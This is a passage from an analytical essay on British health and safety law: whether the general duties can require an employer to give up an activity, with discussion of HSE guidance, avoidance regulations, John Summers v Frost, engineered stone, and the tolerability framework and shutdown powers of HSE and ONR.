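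The essence of a business could simply be what it produces, but its "ethos" suggests values or a way of working. If ethos counts, a method can become part of the purpose. A zoo can display tigers without anyone entering their enclosure, and needs keepers inside only if close contact with the animals is part of what it stands for. Similarly, a glue maker devoted to its founder's recipe could argue that switching to a water-based product, however good, would go against its ethos.

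### Who chooses the description

The company describes its purpose first, because it proposes the design and explains the choice. The inspector does not have to accept that explanation, because HSE judges a design using its own knowledge of the alternatives. An inspector who knew that other firms sold water-based glue to shoe repairers could ask why this company could not. If the case came to trial, the court would decide, and the company would bear the burden of proof under section 40. It might struggle to meet that burden if its account of its purpose looked convenient.

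Two of HSE's other rules prevent a company from claiming that low cost is part of the essence of its business. HSE does not accept a significantly lower cost as a reason to choose a less protective option, and it ignores whether a particular project is financially viable. So the glue company could not argue that its purpose was to make the cheapest glue in Britain and that any safer design would defeat that purpose. The extra cost of the safer design would count only as part of the sacrifice.

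The phrase "comparable functions" in HSE's design guidance suggests another limit. It concerns what a facility does, and perhaps by extension what its product does for the customer. If repaired shoes hold together equally well with either glue, and the repairer can wait for the slower one to dry, using the solvent looks more like a method than a purpose.

HSE has recently used similar reasoning about engineered stone, a manufactured material used for kitchen worktops. Cutting it can release silica dust, which causes silicosis, an incurable lung disease. In a bulletin announcing more than 1,000 inspections of firms that cut the stone, HSE points out that low-silica alternatives of equivalent quality are available, "removing any justification for riskier practices". The bulletin does not mention the essence of a business, but HSE evidently assumes that these firms exist to make good worktops,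 not specifically high-silica ones. Its argument depends on the alternatives being equally good. If they stained or cracked more easily, a firm could reply that its customers wanted a different product, and the dispute would again be about how to describe the business.

Records from before the dispute may help too. A brochure offering adhesives for every trade would undermine a later claim that the company existed to make one solvent-based glue. ONR also expects companies to document their comparison of options and justify the criteria they used to choose one, which makes it harder to invent a purpose afterwards. A well-advised company could still write narrow criteria from the start, but an inspector might then rely on HSE's statement that protected cases are rare. If most firms could protect their existing designs by describing themselves in the same way, the description is probably too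 narrow.

### What authority the passage has

HSE wrote the guidelines to tell its own staff what it believed the law required. They do not bind any court, and HSE acknowledged in the introduction that the courts would ultimately decide whether a duty holder had complied. HSE did not intend the guidelines to cover every circumstance or replace inspectors' professional judgement.

They are also not an Approved Code of Practice, a type of guidance with special legal status. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* explains that following the advice in such a code is enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers. A company that relied on the essence passage would have no such assurance. Quoting the passage might be awkward for an HSE prosecutor, but the court would be free to disagree with HSE.

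HSE also qualified the passage, which applies "depending on the particular legal context and the circumstances in question", but did not say which contexts it had in mind. It probably meant that the passage does not override stricter or more specific law, such as a regulation that requires employers to avoid a certain task where they can. HSE's current account of how it regulates also says that duty holders may undertake certain high-risk activities only with its consent. The passage is therefore best read as a view about the general duties in the 1974 Act, where no other rule decides whether the activity may go ahead.

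Strictly, HSE's advice to inspectors describes what HSE could do, not what the employer must do. The two are closely connected, since it would be strange if the law required a firm to give up its business but HSE could not object when the firm carried on. Still, a court trying an employer after a fatal accident would start from the words of the Act, and could decide that the employer should have stopped even if HSE would have let the work continue.

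The guidelines are also no longer current. In March 2025, HSE's website still offered them to staff as part of its *Expert guidance on risk management*, for use where the work was unusual or there was a risk of disaster. By 30 June 2025, HSE had put them under review and was referring readers to a "historical" version in the National Archives. HSE said it did not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework, but it gave no such assurance about the guidelines for inspectors. The guidelines also contain HSE's advice on baselines and on what counts as sacrifice, so the review could change that advice too.

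HSE does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026. Its current account of how it regulates confirms that it still relies on the tolerability framework, but does not repeat the essence passage. The account refers readers to HSE's *Enforcement Policy Statement (EPS)* for how inspectors decide whether a company has complied with the law. All HSE and local authority staff who take enforcement decisions must follow the EPS. ONR still listed HSE's older guidance among its references in October 2025, several months after HSE had archived it. The passage is still available as a record of what HSE believed for more than twenty years, but HSE has not said whether it still holds that view.

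## Regulations that require a task or substance to be avoided first

Some regulations made under the 1974 Act put avoidance first. Employers must try to keep people off ladders, out of tanks and away from live wires before they turn to harnesses, breathing apparatus or rubber gloves. But nearly all of these duties concern one way of doing a job, on the assumption that somebody will still do the job. The main exceptions are duties that apply whatever the cost of complying, which can leave an employer with no lawful way to continue.

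### The hierarchy of measures

Safety specialists rank precautions in a "hierarchy of control". The employer should first try to remove the hazard, then replace it with something less dangerous, then use engineering such as guards and ventilation, then training and procedures, and finally protective equipment. The closest British law comes to stating this generally is Schedule 1 to *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999*, a list of nine principles from a 1989 European directive. The list begins with "avoiding risks" and "evaluating the risks which cannot be avoided", and puts replacing the dangerous with the less dangerous sixth.

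The list is only a loose ranking. Apart from the first two items, only one sets a priority, placing measures that protect everyone, such as a guard rail, above those that protect one person, such as a harness. ONR nevertheless cites the list to support a full order of preference, which also ranks engineered protection above administrative controls.

Under regulation 4 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999*, the principles of prevention, which begin with "avoiding risks", apply "where an employer implements any preventive and protective measures". They govern how an employer chooses precautions, and the obligation to take precautions comes from elsewhere. On a broad reading, "avoiding risks" includes abandoning the work, so a demolition firm could avoid every risk of demolition by leaving the building alone. The second principle, which is to evaluate risks that "cannot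 be avoided", makes little sense on that reading, because employers could avoid almost every risk and would have hardly any left to evaluate. The phrase probably refers to risks that nobody can avoid while still doing the work. A supporter of the broad reading could answer that it refers to risks that nobody can avoid at a reasonable cost, which would leave plenty to evaluate.

### Five duties to avoid something

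Other regulations apply the idea to particular dangers. *The Manual Handling Operations Regulations 1992* cover lifting and carrying, and *The Work at Height Regulations 2005* cover falls. *The Confined Spaces Regulations 1997* cover places such as tanks, silos and sewers, where a worker could suffocate, drown or burn. *The Electricity at Work Regulations 1989* restrict work near live conductors. For harmful substances, the rule is regulation 7 of the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 (COSHH), *Prevention or control of exposure to substances hazardous to health*.

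| Duty | What the employer must avoid | What continues | When the employer may go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual handling, regulation 4 | The need for employees to do lifting or carrying that could injure them | The job that requires the load to move | If avoiding it is not reasonably practicable. The employer must then assess the risk and reduce it to the lowest level reasonably practicable. |
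| Work at height, regulation 6 | Doing the work at height | "The work" | If there is no reasonably practicable way to do it safely elsewhere. The employer must then prevent falls or, failing that, limit their distance and consequences, so far as is reasonably practicable. |
| Confined spaces, regulation 4 | Entering the space to work | The purpose of the work | If achieving the purpose from outside is not reasonably practicable. Workers must then follow a safe system of work, so far as is reasonably practicable. |
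| COSHH, regulation 7 | Exposing employees to the substance, preferably by replacing it | Work with a safer substance or process | If preventing exposure is not reasonably practicable. The employer must then control exposure adequately. |
| Electricity, regulation 14 | Working dangerously close to a live conductor | The same work with the power off | If it is unreasonable for the conductor to be dead, reasonable to work near it live, and the employer takes suitable precautions. |

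The rules on heights and confined spaces most clearly allow employers to keep pursuing the purpose of the work. A window-cleaning firm must keep its staff on the ground if it is reasonably practicable to "carry out the work safely otherwise than at height". The firm may therefore have to buy long poles, but this rule does not require it to stop cleaning windows. Similarly, whatever the purpose of a job, workers may go into a confined space for it only if achieving that purpose from outside is not reasonably practicable.

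The manual handling rule is less explicit. A builders' merchant whose staff carry sacks of cement could avoid the need to carry them by buying a hoist, having the sacks delivered on pallets, or no longer selling cement. But people need to lift things only because they want to achieve something, and the natural way to remove the need is to achieve it by other means.

Of the five, COSHH is the most open to being read as requiring an employer to give up the activity. Its main duty is to prevent exposure, whatever the purpose of the work, and closing a workshop would do that. The rest of regulation 7 suggests that the employer need not go that far. The preferred method of prevention is to use another "substance or process". If prevention is not reasonably practicable, the employer must reduce the number of people exposed and the quantity of the substance to "the minimum required for the work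 concerned".

The wording of these regulations is a poor guide to what Parliament meant in the 1974 Act, because they came 15 to 31 years later and some of them implement European directives. Neither side can therefore draw a strong argument from it. Supporters of the narrow reading of the Act can point out that even where the law puts avoidance first, it usually requires it only in ways that let the work continue, and that it would be surprising if the general duties went further without saying so. The other side can reply that the drafters of the regulations added words to protect the purpose of the work when they wanted to, and that Parliament put no such words in sections 2 and 3.

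### Cleaning a tank

Suppose the sludge at the bottom of a paint manufacturer's tank gives off solvent vapour. The tank is enclosed and the vapour could make a worker unconscious, so it is a confined space. Cleaning the tank by sending two people in with scrapers would cost £1,000, while hiring a water jet that works through the hatch would cost £4,000.

The sacrifice is the extra £3,000. If one entry in 1,000 under these conditions kills somebody, and preventing a death is valued at £2 million, keeping people out is worth £2,000. The sacrifice is one and a half times the benefit, which is within Locke's factor of three for workers, so the firm must hire the jet and may not send anyone in.

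Now suppose the jet leaves a hard crust that would spoil the next batch of paint. HSE's *Safe work in confined spaces* (2014) requires employers to keep people out where it is reasonably practicable to do the work "thoroughly" from outside. A half-clean tank does not meet that standard, so the firm must consider other methods, such as steam, chemical cleaning, long-handled tools or changes to the tank itself. If none is reasonably practicable, workers may go in under a safe system of work. HSE wants employers to remove the source of danger first, for example by purging the vapour, and then decide what other precautions the entry needs.

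Leaving the tank dirty would keep everyone out and involve no hire costs. HSE does not list this option, because employers have to look for measures that allow the work "to be carried out properly". The assumption that the work will be done has more authority than HSE's old advice about the essence of a business, because it appears in an Approved Code of Practice.

As with the glue factory, much depends on how the firm describes its purpose. If it only needs a clean container for the next batch, a removable liner might make cleaning unnecessary. But the firm goes on making paint however it describes its purpose. HSE likewise accepts that tunnelling may be the best overall option even though it creates a confined space.

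Regulation 5 of *The Confined Spaces Regulations 1997* has no exception for cost. Nobody may enter a confined space until the employer has prepared "suitable and sufficient" arrangements for rescue. If a tank's hatch is too narrow for a rescuer to get an unconscious worker out, it is unlawful to enter the tank to clean it, however much the firm would lose by leaving it dirty. HSE can grant an exemption only if it is satisfied that this will not prejudice anyone's health and safety. Unless the firm can enlarge the hatch or find another cleaning method, it may have to scrap the tank.

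### *John Summers v Frost*

The classic case on a duty without a cost limit is *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost*, which concerned a grindstone. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment (1954), Frost, a qualified fitter for 25 years, was grinding a four-inch piece of metal at a steelworks near Chester in November 1951 when the metal slipped and the wheel injured his thumb. The wheel turned at about 1,450 revolutions a minute. It had a hood over the top and a tool rest below, but six or seven inches were exposed so that people could use it.

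Section 14(1) of the Factories Act 1937 required employers to fence "every dangerous part of any machinery" securely. The trial judge decided that the hood and rest were enough. He said the company could have covered the wheel completely, but then it would have been "no use as a machine". The Court of Appeal reversed his decision by two to one. Lord Justice Somervell, who dissented, did not think the exposed part was dangerous. It was an ordinary grindstone with no record of accidents, and Frost's own expert had found nothing wrong with it.

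Somervell nevertheless accepted that *Miller v William Boothman* (1944) bound the court on the wider point that section 14 could require a fence that made a machine unusable. He found this hard to believe, because Parliament "cannot have intended to prohibit the use of rotating grindstones". He thought a section about fencing would be a curious way to ban certain machines, and he hoped that the House of Lords would settle the matter.

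The Lords did so the following year. The report of the House of Lords' *John Summers & Sons Ld. v Frost* (1955) lists "Compliance with Act rendering machine unusable" among the subjects of the case. According to LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (2018), a summary for students, the company argued that it had to fence the wheel only as far as continued use allowed. It lost because the duty was absolute. The duty covered only dangerous parts, but it applied to them regardless of cost or usefulness. Another summary, *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost*, explains that a part was dangerous if it was a reasonably foreseeable cause of injury, and that employers had to allow for workers' lapses.

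The Act prohibited the use of a dangerous grinding wheel without a secure fence. It did not ban grinding itself, but if every secure fence made the wheel useless, there was no lawful way to use it. The owner could not argue that the loss was too great, because the loss was legally irrelevant. If the duty had been to fence the wheel so far as was reasonably practicable, the owner could have counted the loss of the machine as part of the sacrifice, and a court might well have found that loss grossly disproportionate to the risk of a crushed thumb. It might have decided differently about a machine that earned little and often killed people. A qualified duty can therefore also make a machine unusable, but only if losing the machine is not grossly disproportionate to the risk.

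An older case, *Davies v Thomas Owen* (1919), shows the difference even more plainly. The logs were too big for a circular saw with its guards on, so the employer removed the guards and somebody was injured. Lord Shepherd told the House of Lords in 1963 that the jury had found it was not commercially practicable to fence the saw securely, but the appeal court held that this made no difference (Hansard, *The Factories Act 1961, Section 14(2)*).

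Even so, the steel company in *Summers* stood to lose only a grindstone, and Somervell noted that Frost could have used other appliances. The same duty would have been far more serious for a firm that only sharpened knives on a wheel, since it could have ended the whole business.

Politicians understood that an absolute duty could work as a ban. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 1963), the MP Niall MacDermot said that factory law generally began with absolute protection and then used regulations to exempt machines, such as circular saws, that nobody could guard completely. He wanted to extend the absolute duty to objects that machines threw out. The minister William Whitelaw replied that this would make it "impossible legally to use many machines" then in common use.

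MacDermot also complained that regulations for grindstones had been in draft for 14 years. Hansard's *Abrasive Wheels* shows that regulations on grinding wheels came into force only in April 1971, 16 years after the Lords' decision. Industry had evidently not given up grinding, because inspectors received reports of about 460 dangerous incidents of wheels bursting in 1972. An absolute duty may therefore prohibit an activity in law long before the activity stops in practice, if it ever does.

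Regulation 11 of the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 has replaced section 14 for machinery. It requires fixed guards enclosing every dangerous part only where practicable, and otherwise accepts other kinds of protection.

### Limits that cost cannot excuse today

Some of the avoidance duties contain strict requirements. *Prevention or control of exposure to substances hazardous to health* requires an employer who cannot reasonably prevent exposure to control it "adequately". The employer may judge adequacy only by the nature of the substance and the nature and degree of the exposure, so cost is irrelevant. If there is an official exposure limit, control is inadequate whenever exposure exceeds it. A workshop that could not stay within the limit even with extraction fans and respirators would have to stop the process, however profitable it was. This is probably rare, because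 a good respirator is cheap compared with closing.

*The Electricity at Work Regulations 1989* set a different kind of limit on live electrical work. They allow a person to work near a live conductor only if switching off the power would be unreasonable and working there would be reasonable. Suppose a cable supplies a hospital ward that cannot do without power, and the space around it is so cramped that an electrician would probably touch it. Switching off the power and working near the live cable would both be unreasonable, so nobody may do the job until the hospital arranges another supply, though the hospital can stay open in the meantime.

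The test here is what is reasonable "in all the circumstances", which seems wide enough to include the patients' needs. ONR's approach to reasonable practicability, by contrast, excludes losses outside the duty holder's own undertaking.

### Engineered stone in Britain and Australia

Engineered stone can contain up to 95% crystalline silica. Workers who cut it can develop silicosis within months or years, whereas it may take decades in people who work with natural stone. Two young workers died in 2024, which led MPs, trade unions and doctors to call for action. Britain and Australia have responded very differently.

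In May 2026, HSE issued guidance under COSHH telling employers to switch to low-silica stone, suppress dust with water, provide respirators and check workers' health regularly. It also planned to inspect stone-cutting firms over the following 12 months. Dry cutting can expose workers to five to ten times as much silica dust as wet cutting.

Under COSHH, a firm must replace a hazardous substance with one that eliminates or reduces the risk, so far as is reasonably practicable, before it relies on controls such as water and respirators. If HSE is right that low-silica stone is just as good, the only sacrifice is the extra cost of the new stone, and few firms could show that this was grossly disproportionate to the risk of an incurable disease. The qualified duty would then come close to a ban on high-silica stone for most worktops. But it would apply firm by firm, so an employer with an unusual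 order could still try to prove that no substitute was suitable.

That argument is not available in Australia, where businesses have been banned since 1 July 2024 from manufacturing, supplying, processing or installing engineered stone benchtops, panels and slabs. There are exceptions for work such as repairing or removing stone already in place. The ban covers products with as little as 1% crystalline silica, which includes many sold as low-silica. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, had found no scientific evidence of a silica content below which the material was safe to work with. Britain and Australia therefore disagree both about whether low-silica engineered stone is an adequate substitute and about how to make firms use a substitute. Britain has also banned some substances outright, including the dye chemical 2-naphthylamine.

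Under either policy, kitchen fitters can still supply worktops, using low-silica stone in Britain and granite, porcelain or timber in Australia. A British workshop that specialises in engineered stone can carry on its trade with the same saws by ordering different slabs. An Australian one had to give up its main material, but could use many of the same skills on natural stone. It would be an exaggeration to say that either workshop had to stop making worktops.

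Manufacturers of high-silica slabs are in a harder position, because they lose the product unless they can change their recipe, and a company that makes nothing else may have to close. Australia's legislators could weigh that loss before imposing a ban. In Britain, the duty to switch falls on the workshop as an employer, and the workshop counts only its own sacrifice. If enough workshops have to switch, a manufacturer could lose its whole British market without anyone having weighed that loss against the risk.

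## The unacceptable region and who can stop an activity under it

Weighing risk against sacrifice sets no upper limit on risk, so an owner can refuse to close a plant, however dangerous, if closing it would cost enough. HSE and ONR set an upper limit in a policy called the tolerability of risk framework. Above that limit they regard an activity as unacceptable and in principle rule it out, whatever its benefits. But the framework guides the regulators' own decisions and adds nothing to the employer's duty under the 1974 Act. To stop an activity, regulators need a separate legal power, such as a ban, a licence or a prohibition notice.

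### From nuclear power stations to all workplaces

HSE first published the framework in 1988, to explain how it controlled the risks of nuclear power stations, and revised it in 1992. It published the general version, which covers every risk under the 1974 Act, as *Reducing risks, protecting people* in 2001, after a discussion document drew more than 150 responses.

HSE draws the framework as a triangle, with the greatest risks in the unacceptable region at the top, tolerable risks in the middle, and broadly acceptable risks, which people regard as trivial in daily life, at the bottom. People put up with tolerable risks for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that the risks are properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically. A risk's position depends on the danger to each individual and on "societal concerns", HSE's term for wider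 repercussions such as the public reaction to a rail disaster or unfairness to children and other vulnerable people.

The unacceptable region rests on an equity-based criterion, under which everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, usually expressed as a maximum risk that nobody should have to bear. HSE added this criterion because, in its view, utility-based criteria put no upper limit on risk when used alone. Asquith's test in *Edwards* is utility-based in HSE's terms, since it compares the cost of a precaution with its benefit. Cost and benefit still dominate in the two lower regions.

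Under paragraph 122 of the document, HSE would rule out any activity in the top region "as a matter of principle", whatever its benefits, unless someone can modify the activity so that the risk falls into a lower region or there are "exceptional reasons" to retain it.

The plant in the earlier worked example exposed each of its 100 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 chance of death every year. If the risk were four times as high, at 1 in 5,000, removing it would be worth £40,000 a year. Closing the large plant, which earns £3 million, would cost 75 times as much, so even on the broad reading of the Act the owner could keep it open. But under HSE's framework the risk would be unacceptable because it exceeds the limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the £3 million would be irrelevant. The safety system that removes 80% of the risk would bring it down to 1 in 25,000, and the plant could continue.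 If no such system existed, HSE would in principle rule the plant out.

HSE does not define "exceptional reasons" in that paragraph. Large benefits cannot be enough, because benefits are not supposed to count in the top region. The clearest example comes later in the document, where HSE accepts that the emergency services may have to briefly take intolerable risks to save lives. Forbidding that would leave people in danger, so the exception is justified by safety rather than profit. But HSE also observes that what is tolerable may differ "in peace or war", which suggests that a grave national need could change which risks count as intolerable.

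### Where HSE puts the limits

HSE gives figures only for risks of death.

| Risk | Limit of what is tolerable | Whom or what the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| A worker dies | 1 in 1,000 a year | Any substantial category of workers, for a large part of a working life |
| A member of the public dies | 1 in 10,000 a year | People who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society" |
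| One accident kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | A single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site |

The figures for individuals come from HSE's work on nuclear power. HSE usually applies them to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, partly to stop employers from diluting a risk by sharing it among more workers. If a job carried a 1 in 500 chance of death each year, an employer who replaced the worker every three months would reduce each worker's risk to 1 in 2,000. HSE would still assess the risk to someone who did the job all year.

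The accident figure comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the studies, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The figure can rule out a site even when no individual is in great danger. For example, a fuel depot might have 1,000 people living around it and an explosion expected once in 4,000 years, which would kill whichever 50 residents were downwind. Each resident's yearly risk would be 1 in 80,000, well within the limit for the public, but the depot would exceed the limit for accidents.

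These figures are guidelines for people to interpret "with commonsense", and HSE may adapt them to society's concerns or preferences. The accident figure applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE proposed it particularly for cases where there is some choice about accepting the hazard, giving the example of a chemical site "continuing to operate next to a housing estate". HSE evidently thought closing an existing site could be a real choice, at least for policymakers.

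HSE also admits that the individual limits "rarely bite". It derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers died in farming, forestry and related work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. Both rates are far below the limit of 1 in 1,000, although a few jobs within an industry can be much more dangerous than its average.

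Societal concerns often matter more than the calculated risk. The average person's yearly risk of dying from the use of gas was about 1 in 1.5 million in the late 1990s, which is low enough to be broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were endangering their tenants to save the cost of a simple safety check. In HSE's view, society also finds some risks unacceptable because the consequences would be too extreme, "however small the likelihood". If the likelihood is highly uncertain, HSE's procedure is to assume that the event will happen and concentrate on its consequences. A new kind of hazard could therefore fall in the unacceptable region without anyone calculating its probability, though whether its consequences are "too extreme" is a matter of judgement.

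HSE applies a stricter risk threshold to proposed housing near chemical plants. It usually advises planning authorities against significant housing developments there if a hypothetical resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the limit for the public. HSE reasons that refusing permission costs relatively little compared with making existing developments safer. The same reasoning would support a stricter approach to starting a hazardous activity than to stopping one. But here the housebuilder gives something up, not the owner of the chemical plant, and HSE only gives advice.

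### From an unacceptable risk to a ban

HSE did not write paragraph 122 as an instruction to employers to close, though an employer could easily read it that way. The preface says that the document explains how HSE makes decisions and is not guidance to individual duty holders on what they need to do. Many employers had told HSE that they wanted to copy its approach. HSE welcomed this, provided they recognised that a regulator works in a different context. For example, HSE looks at risks more broadly than it expects a duty holder to.

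HSE also takes the steps that lead to a ban. It first asks whether existing good practice controls the hazard well enough and, if not, looks for other options. HSE describes two situations in which no option will bring the risk down to a tolerable level. The risk may be so high, and so inherently hard to control, that nobody could be confident that any reasonable measure would work. Or experts may consider the controls adequate while society does not, either because most people doubt that firms will always follow them or because they doubt that anyone should run the risk at all. In both situations, HSE undertakes to "give consideration to banning" the activity.

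Such a ban needs legislation. In 2001, the Health and Safety Commission, which HSE advised, could propose regulations to the Secretary of State. HSE itself now assesses possible changes to the law and consults businesses, trade unions, professional bodies and safety groups on all its legislative proposals. A firm that would lose its trade can therefore object before a ban takes effect and point to the activity's benefits, even though the framework treats those benefits as irrelevant once a risk is in the top region.

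HSE says that outright bans are relatively rare, and its three examples from 2001 are all old restrictions that later regulations continued:

- The Carcinogenic Substances Regulations 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, the dye chemical. It is a potent carcinogen that turns from a solid straight into a vapour, so exposure is very hard to control.
- Potters may not use glazes that contain lead in a form the body readily absorbs. The ban was more than 40 years old in 2001. Glazes containing raw lead had poisoned many pottery workers until manufacturers learned to fuse the lead into a glass and grind it up, which made it much less harmful. Using the safer glazes became good practice and then a legal requirement.
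- The Control of Lead at Work Regulations 1998 bar people under 18, and women who could become pregnant, from certain jobs in lead smelting, lead refining and battery manufacture. HSE gives the rule on young people as its example of a ban based on societal concerns.

The bans differ in how much they make anyone give up. Potteries could still glaze pots, and battery factories could still make batteries with other workers. Only the first ban ended a whole line of production, because companies had to stop making 2-naphthylamine. HSE explained that it had kept the bans on the chemical and the glazes because, with alternatives in accepted use, the effort needed to control the risk would be disproportionate. It did not argue, even for 2-naphthylamine, that benefits were irrelevant. HSE's reasoning is close to the ordinary weighing of risk against sacrifice, except that the government did the weighing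 once for the whole country and left no employer free to argue for an exception.

HSE often has milder measures to try before a ban. It believes it can calm many societal concerns by tightening the rules in stages, from guidance to codes of practice, then detailed regulations and finally licensing. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, ministers asked for a licensing scheme for certain adventure activities, although the historic risk of death was low. HSE notes that governments normally reserve licensing for activities that could seriously endanger large numbers of people, such as making explosives. The scheme came into force in 1996 and allowed licensed centres to continue taking teenagers canoeing.

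A ban can also fail to remove a hazard that is already widespread. HSE gives the example of asbestos, which somebody has to strip out of old buildings before demolition, however dangerous it is.

Regulations sometimes make the lower edge of the unacceptable region a legal limit. COSHH contained maximum exposure limits for certain dangerous substances, which HSE placed at the boundary between the unacceptable and tolerable regions. The regulations required exposure to stay below these limits, and HSE did not derive them from the 1 in 1,000 figure or any other probability of death.

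Even where no ban or fixed limit exists, section 22 of the 1974 Act allows an inspector to serve a prohibition notice on a single employer whose activity involves a risk of serious personal injury. The notice stops the activity until the employer fixes the problem. The inspector does not have to show that the risk exceeds any figure in the framework, and a risk above one of those figures does not stop the activity unless someone uses a power of this kind.

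### What ONR separates

ONR states the relationship between the law and the framework more plainly than HSE does. Its October 2025 guide describes the legal duty to reduce risks as "separate from" the concept of tolerability. A risk can be unacceptable even though the duty holder has made it as low as reasonably practicable, and it can be broadly acceptable while the duty holder is in breach because a cheap precaution would have made it lower still. An earlier ONR policy statement, *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), goes further, stating that no legally derived duty requires risks to be tolerable and that tolerability is "our policy to inform our regulatory decisions".

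If this is right, the unacceptable region does not settle the question that section 3(1) left open. The narrow and broad readings apply to a plant in that region just as they do to any other. A court might disagree with ONR, but it would have to find a duty to keep risks tolerable somewhere in the Act, which does not mention tolerability.

The region still affects how ONR weighs risk against sacrifice. ONR uses nine numerical targets to divide the regions for nuclear sites. The upper level of each target, the Basic Safety Level, marks the start of the unacceptable region. Above that level, ONR expects a very high disproportion between sacrifice and risk before an operator may refuse a measure, and it assumes that further improvements will very probably be reasonably practicable. ONR also tells its inspectors that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. An operator who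 argues mainly from the cost of improvements will therefore have great difficulty persuading ONR that it has met the duty.

Some of the targets are legal limits as well as policy. The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 limit the radiation dose a worker may receive, and ONR uses those limits as Basic Safety Levels. An operator who exceeds one must get back within it, even if the measures needed are not reasonably practicable.

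### When ONR expects a plant to stop

As a nuclear plant ages, its materials deteriorate and its safety margins can shrink. If ONR judges the risks of an ageing facility to be intolerable, it expects the operator to stop operating it "unless there is no safer alternative". The exception matters for storage facilities, where ONR notes that shutting down may do nothing to reduce the risk. A reactor is usually much less dangerous once it has shut down than at full power, but radioactive waste in an old silo will still be there, and somebody has to look after it until there is a better place to put it.

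The 2024 policy contains a second version of the exception. ONR will let a facility continue above a Basic Safety Level only if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. ONR also wants a clear plan for reducing the risk as soon as reasonably practicable after that.

The two versions could lead to different results for an ageing reactor that earns £200 million a year. Under the 2025 guide, it should stop operating, because shutting it down is clearly a safer alternative. Under the 2024 policy, the operator could argue that giving up £200 million a year is not reasonably practicable and that no other option is left. The case would then depend on whether closure counts as a measure, which is where the two readings of the Act differ. ONR probably does not intend the more lenient result, because it also says in the 2024 policy that no facility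 should operate at such a level of risk "unless there is no alternative", and shutting down a reactor is clearly an alternative.

ONR has legal powers to enforce this expectation. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, it can attach conditions to a reactor's licence in the interests of safety, and the standard licence has 36. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case. Condition 15 requires regular safety reviews, which ONR expects to look at least ten years ahead. Condition 31 requires the operator to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site if ONR directs it to. Breaking a condition is an offence punishable by an unlimited fine or prison. ONR can also withhold permission for the next stage of a project or serve a prohibition notice.

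An operator directed to shut down under condition 31 therefore has a legal duty to stop, which comes from the licence. ONR can bring about closure this way even if the general duty in the 1974 Act does not require it. This route exists only where there is a licence, so it does not cover a glue factory in the same region of the triangle.

ONR's 2024 policy is less clear about what ONR would do if an operator has taken every reasonably practicable step and is still above a Basic Safety Level. In one passage, a finding that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable leads directly to permission, or to no enforcement action. In another, ONR will consider shutting down any facility that exceeds a Basic Safety Level. The tests in ONR's flowchart for a facility in the unacceptable region are whether the circumstances are exceptional, whether the operator has a robust strategy for dealing with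 the hazard, and whether any short-term options remain. Presumably an old waste store would pass these tests and a reactor that could simply be switched off would not, but ONR gives no worked example.

New facilities get less latitude than existing ones. ONR's policy is that a new plant should at least meet the Basic Safety Levels, and it expects modern standards to bring the risk much lower. The argument that a reactor has to keep running because there is no safer alternative does not apply to one that has not been built. An applicant who could not meet the levels would probably have to change the design or give up the project.

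ONR may soon be able to weigh some of the national factors that it now excludes from these decisions. In March 2026, the UK government promised to legislate so that ONR can consider national security, the climate and economic growth. ONR could then have a lawful reason to let an important power station stay open when it would have closed a less useful plant with the same risk. That would be hard to reconcile with ruling out unacceptable activities whatever their benefits, unless ONR treats such cases as exceptional.

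### Licences, bans and justification as evidence about the Act

These separate powers give the narrow reading some support, but not much. Britain has specific ways of deciding whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. A reactor needs a licence, regulations can ban a chemical, and a new use of radiation must do more good than harm to meet the rules on justification. Much of this would seem unnecessary if the general duties already obliged employers to give up activities that were too dangerous for what they earned. That suggests Parliament left these schemes to decide whether an activity may go ahead, and used the 1974 Act to govern how employers carry it on. However, the licensing law dates from 1965 and the ban on 2-naphthylamine from 1967, so they show at most that Parliament knew of such methods in 1974, not what it meant to leave out of the Act. The schemes would also be useful on the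 broad reading, because a licence lets a regulator check a reactor before anyone is at risk, and a ban spares inspectors from arguing about cost with one firm after another. Licensing is also not always about whether an activity should exist. Adventure centres need licences because parents want competent instructors, and ONR examines whether a reactor would be safe, not whether the country needs it. Finally, most hazardous businesses need no licence and face no ban. The inference implies that nobody has to ask whether their activities are worth the risks, and it is far from obvious that Parliament intended that.

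### The 2026 expert panel

Some critics now think that the nuclear industry applies the framework too strictly. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce argued in November 2025 that the government, "not individual regulators", must define the national standard for what is tolerable. Responding in March 2026, the UK government called the framework a well-respected tool but said that the nuclear sector's interpretation had drifted towards excessive caution. It promised an independent expert panel to examine how the sector applies the framework and to define its terms clearly. The panel was due to report by June 2026.

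The panel's remit is narrow because the government ruled out any review of the framework, the legal dose limits or the standard scientific model of radiation harm, which assumes that even the smallest dose carries some risk. The regulators must consider the panel's advice and put it into their guidance "as appropriate". The government will take further action if the result disappoints it.

The government's main complaint also concerns the bottom of the triangle. It cites ONR's target for the public of 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year from a nuclear site, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 from all sources. The government believes this target leads regulators to demand expensive improvements that bring no health benefit. Relaxing it would save operators money on precautions, but it would not change the limit at which a plant becomes too dangerous to run. The panel could change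 that limit only if it also redefined "intolerable".

The panel does not appear to have published a report by early December 2026. The delays Wangmo reported in September are consistent with a missed June deadline.

### ONR's draft principles

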